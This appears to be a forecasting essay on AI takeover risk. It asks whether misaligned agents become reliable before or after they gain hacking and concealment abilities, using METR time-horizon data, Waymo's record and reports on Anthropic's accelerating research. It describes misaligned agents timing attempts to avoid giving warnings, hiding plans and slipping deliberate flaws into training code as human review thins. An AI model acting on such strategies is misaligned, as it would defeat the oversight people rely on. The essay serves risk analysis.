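Premise 6 is that reliability arrives no later than the other abilities a takeover needs, such as breaking into well-defended systems and hiding from the people who run them. The order in which these abilities arrive matters more than the date. If reliability comes last, people may see failed attempts before one can succeed, which would give them some time to respond.

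### The order of events

Suppose misaligned agents already have every ability except reliability. They get each step of a 100-step plan right 95% of the time, can't repair their mistakes, and halve their error rate every six months. An attempt at the plan now would succeed 0.6% of the time, rising to 8% after six months, 28% after a year, and 53% after eighteen months. If agents made one attempt at each of these points, there would be about a 65% chance that the first three all failed, giving people three warnings in a year. If developers halved the error rate every two months, the same three warnings would come within four months. An agent that could judge its own odds might also wait until they were good, and then people would get no warnings.

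If reliability comes first, agents will do ordinary work dependably while they are still poor at hacking or concealment. Their lack of skill would protect people, but there would be few accidents to warn of the danger. Firms would drop their reviewers and give agents more access, which would seem sensible because the agents rarely made mistakes. By the time agents gained the last missing ability, they would already be running many of the systems they needed to control. People would have had time to prepare, but little evidence that they should, beyond laboratory tests of the missing abilities.

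A fast loop of AI improving AI might allow everything to arrive within a few months, in which case people would get neither the failed attempts nor the time. Premise 6 fails only if reliability comes last.

So far the abilities have arrived at different times. Agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026 while still misjudging whether those systems were real, so hacking is ahead of reliability. Reasoning without writing anything down, which would help an agent hide a plan, is far behind, at about three minutes for the best model measured. If this order continues, reliability at ordinary work will arrive after hacking and before sustained concealment. Premise 6 would then hold, because reliability would not be the last ability to arrive. But the agent would also have to be reliable at concealment, which customers don't pay for.

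### How far reliability trails capability

Time horizons give a rough idea of how long reliability takes to catch up. For most recent models, METR's 80% horizon is between a sixth and a tenth of the 50% horizon. By the time the 80% horizon reaches a given task length, the 50% horizon is therefore six to ten times as long. If horizons grow at a steady pace:

lag = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

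*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about METR's enlarged task suite, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the lag between a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon of the same length is 9 to 12 months. This fits the roughly nine months between GPT-5's 50% horizon and Mythos Preview's slightly longer 80% horizon.

On METR's curve, the lag for reaching 99% is always 3.3 times the lag for 80%, which makes it 31 to 40 months. The table compares this with the other curves researchers have fitted to METR's data, using the same doubling time for each.

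| Curve | Lag from 50% to 80% | Lag from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, 80% horizon a sixth of the 50% horizon | 9 months | 31 months |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon | 12 months | 40 months |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 10 months | 37 months |
| Ord's original constant failure rate | 6 months | 22 months |

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 17 hours. On METR's curve, the best agents would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of that length in the first half of 2027, and 99% between the end of 2028 and the autumn of 2029. For tasks that take a person a month, about ten times as long, each date is a year later.

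The lag for 80% is fairly well supported. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had historically moved together. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which gives each model its own slope, with a version that gives all models the same slope and so fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. The shared slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures.

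The estimated lag for 99% reliability is much less certain. METR has no measurements at 99%, so the figure extrapolates far beyond the data. Models also sometimes fail trivial tasks. If an agent fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, longer horizons won't make it 99% reliable until developers fix those failures too.

Both lags also depend on the doubling time. If it is seven months, METR's first estimate of the long-run rate, the lags become 18 to 23 months for 80% and 60 to 77 months for 99%. The LessWrong post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

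These figures describe tidy software tasks. Naam calculated that the 80% horizons OpenAI and Google report from their own work are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates for the same models. Even if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, it would trail by another 18 or 19 months, and Naam argues that it improves more slowly. Nobody has measured how difficulty rises with length beyond 30 hours, so the lag there could be shorter or longer.

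Part of the lag also comes from missing skills rather than inconsistency. A buyer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always solved could have given it those tasks with no lag, and a misaligned agent whose plan needed only those tasks would not have had to wait either.

### What self-driving cars took

Self-driving cars show how slowly reliability can arrive even when companies badly want it. Google began its project in 2009, and by 2015 one of its cars had driven a blind passenger around Austin with nobody else on board. Waymo, which grew out of the project, did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, in Phoenix. In August 2023, it won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a rival, Cruise. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian,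 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

Waymo's reports to California's regulator show how quickly its self-driving cars became more reliable. Test drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and about once every 30,000 miles in 2020, a 24-fold improvement in five years. At that pace, failures per mile would fall to a tenth in about three and a half years. The measure is crude, because companies judged for themselves which takeovers to report and the routes changed from year to year.

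By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimated that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars still made rare mistakes, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because they had driven past stopped school buses.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance team until 2022, said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. Each further nine takes about the same amount of work, a process he calls the "march of nines". He thought his team had got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. He expected useful agents to take about a decade. He thought production software has the same problem, because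 one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data.

Going from 80% to 99% success means cutting failures to a twentieth. At the rate Waymo reduced its failures from 2015 to 2020, that would take nearly five years. METR's curve gives 22 to 28 months for the same step. The two estimates use different measures of failure, but the comparison suggests that METR's curve is optimistic if agents become reliable only as fast as Waymo's cars did.

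Software agents have several advantages over self-driving cars in becoming reliable. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and try again for a few cents, but a car can't undo a collision. A developer can make thousands of copies of a practice environment overnight. Waymo had to build vehicles, map streets and win approval place by place, whereas an AI company can release a better model to all its customers on the same day. These advantages are greatest in work that a program can check and people can undo. Payments, medical decisions, changes to live systems and the irreversible steps of a secret plan are more like driving.

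Agents also have the disadvantage that customers ask them to do thousands of jobs, many of them unlike anything in training. A car does one job, so its developer can collect millions of miles of driving experience.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI developers may now have an advantage that carmakers lacked, because AI does part of their research. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or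 three times.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

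METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

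Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could name the kinds of evidence it saw, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, but couldn't publish the contents. It also cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The full evidence may therefore not make a stronger case, although METR's willingness to state its conclusion after seeing it is some evidence for that conclusion.

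On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The doubled pace applies to tasks with clear specifications, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader abilities. If time horizons also doubled twice as fast, the lag would fall to about 5 or 6 months for 80% reliability and 15 to 20 months for 99%. That probably overstates the effect, because the tenfold-a-year rate already includes some of the faster period.

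### How forecasters read the assessment

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. To work out how much faster researchers must be working, she starts from the fact that overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

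rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power is fixed, algorithms need four to nine times the labour to improve two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the labour needed is now perhaps ten times as much. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that some Anthropic staff reported. METR gave those reports little weight because they came from informal polls with little deliberation, so they only weakly support her estimate. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

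Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, became much more confident that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce a larger one, even with a fixed amount of computing power. The doubled pace counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any speed-up, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks people couldn't handle.

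Fast automation of research brings every date forward, which shortens the delay between AI agents gaining other abilities and becoming reliable. An intelligence explosion could eliminate that delay almost entirely.

Lifland and colleagues were more convinced. Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had thought there was an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

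The forecasters' methods give dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the forecasts, and some of the other methods extrapolate from Anthropic's own data or its staff's estimates of their productivity. If Anthropic's pace has another explanation, most of the methods will be wrong for the same reason.

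Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the assessment and noted that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He added that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Customers, and anyone who relies on accidents in public use as a warning, therefore find out late how fast agents are improving.

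### Whether laboratories need reliable agents

A superhuman AI researcher would presumably be reliable, but laboratories could speed up their research a great deal before they had one. Forecasters have already lowered their estimate of how much reliability is needed. Kokotajlo had thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. In April he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the change).

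On METR's trend, even a one-year horizon would not arrive until early 2029. The best 80% horizon METR had measured by May 2026 was 3.1 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it would take more than nine doublings, or about 34 months. A forecast of 2027 therefore requires faster growth than METR's trend, or AI researchers that need less reliability than Kokotajlo assumed. By August, Lifland and colleagues were no longer sure what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and had begun using programmers' speed-up and companies' revenue as alternatives.

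Laboratories already use agents that fail often. Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. A bank would probably not let an agent with that success rate make payments by itself. At Anthropic, an engineer directs the agent and reviews its code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

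A laboratory can also try a task many times and keep the best result. Cotra noted in March that, of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A laboratory with good tests can use the model for all 14, including the ten it does too unreliably for a customer who needs the job done right the first time.

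In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tested how much such help speeds up research. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task suits agents well because anyone can time the program and see whether a change helped.

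Errors do more damage in other research, where a hidden flaw in an experiment can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks and a bug in a large training run can waste an enormous amount of computing power. METR reported that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Laboratories probably need better judgement from agents before they need the consistency that customers want.

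Research agents could therefore speed up progress in hacking, planning and persuasion while still making mistakes that a paying customer would reject. Reliability would come after those abilities, leaving time for warnings. But developers could then use the same agents to improve reliability, shortening that time just when it is most useful to people.

The gap would also be harder to use inside a laboratory, because scrutiny is declining there. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if engineers spend the same hours on review, each line gets an eighth of the attention it did before. A deliberate flaw in code that trains the next model would be among the most dangerous flaws to miss.

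### What could slow the commercial pull

Buyers are not yet losing interest. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The developers earned this from agents that still make mistakes, so the revenue is evidence that they can afford to work on reliability, but not that they have to.

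AI reviewers are likely to get cheaper and better, which could weaken the commercial incentive to make agents reliable. This would slow progress on the model's own reliability only if customer demand were the main reason for that progress. Developers who want agents to run long research projects would still train for reliability, and cheap checks help them do so by letting them score more kinds of work.

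Liability probably strengthens the commercial pressure for reliability in the long run. If firms were strictly liable, they would wait for more reliable agents. That would delay developers' revenue but increase the reward for the first developer to meet the higher standard. But one serious accident can end a company's effort before it gets that far, as happened at Cruise.

Regulators could do more by requiring a person to approve certain decisions however good the agent is. For the firm whose mistakes cost $10,000 each and whose reviewer costs $20 per task and catches 90% of them, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability saves $20 per task in mistakes and review if it may then drop the reviewer. If the law makes it keep the reviewer, it saves only $9. The rule would also mean that a person still had to approve the payment, which protects people whatever the agent's goals are. It would not affect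 agents used inside the laboratories unless it covered them too.

In the autumn of 2026, several people proposed slowing AI development directly. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait would give people two or three extra months per generation, which is less time than horizons have recently taken to double. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said it would slow down only if rivals at or near the frontier did the same in a way others could verify.

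During a pause on training stronger models, customers would still want fewer mistakes, and developers would have more reason to make their existing models reliable because they couldn't sell stronger ones. Reliability would then catch up while hacking and strategic planning abilities stayed the same. People would gain time to work on alignment and security, but by the end of the pause the failures that might have warned them would be rarer.
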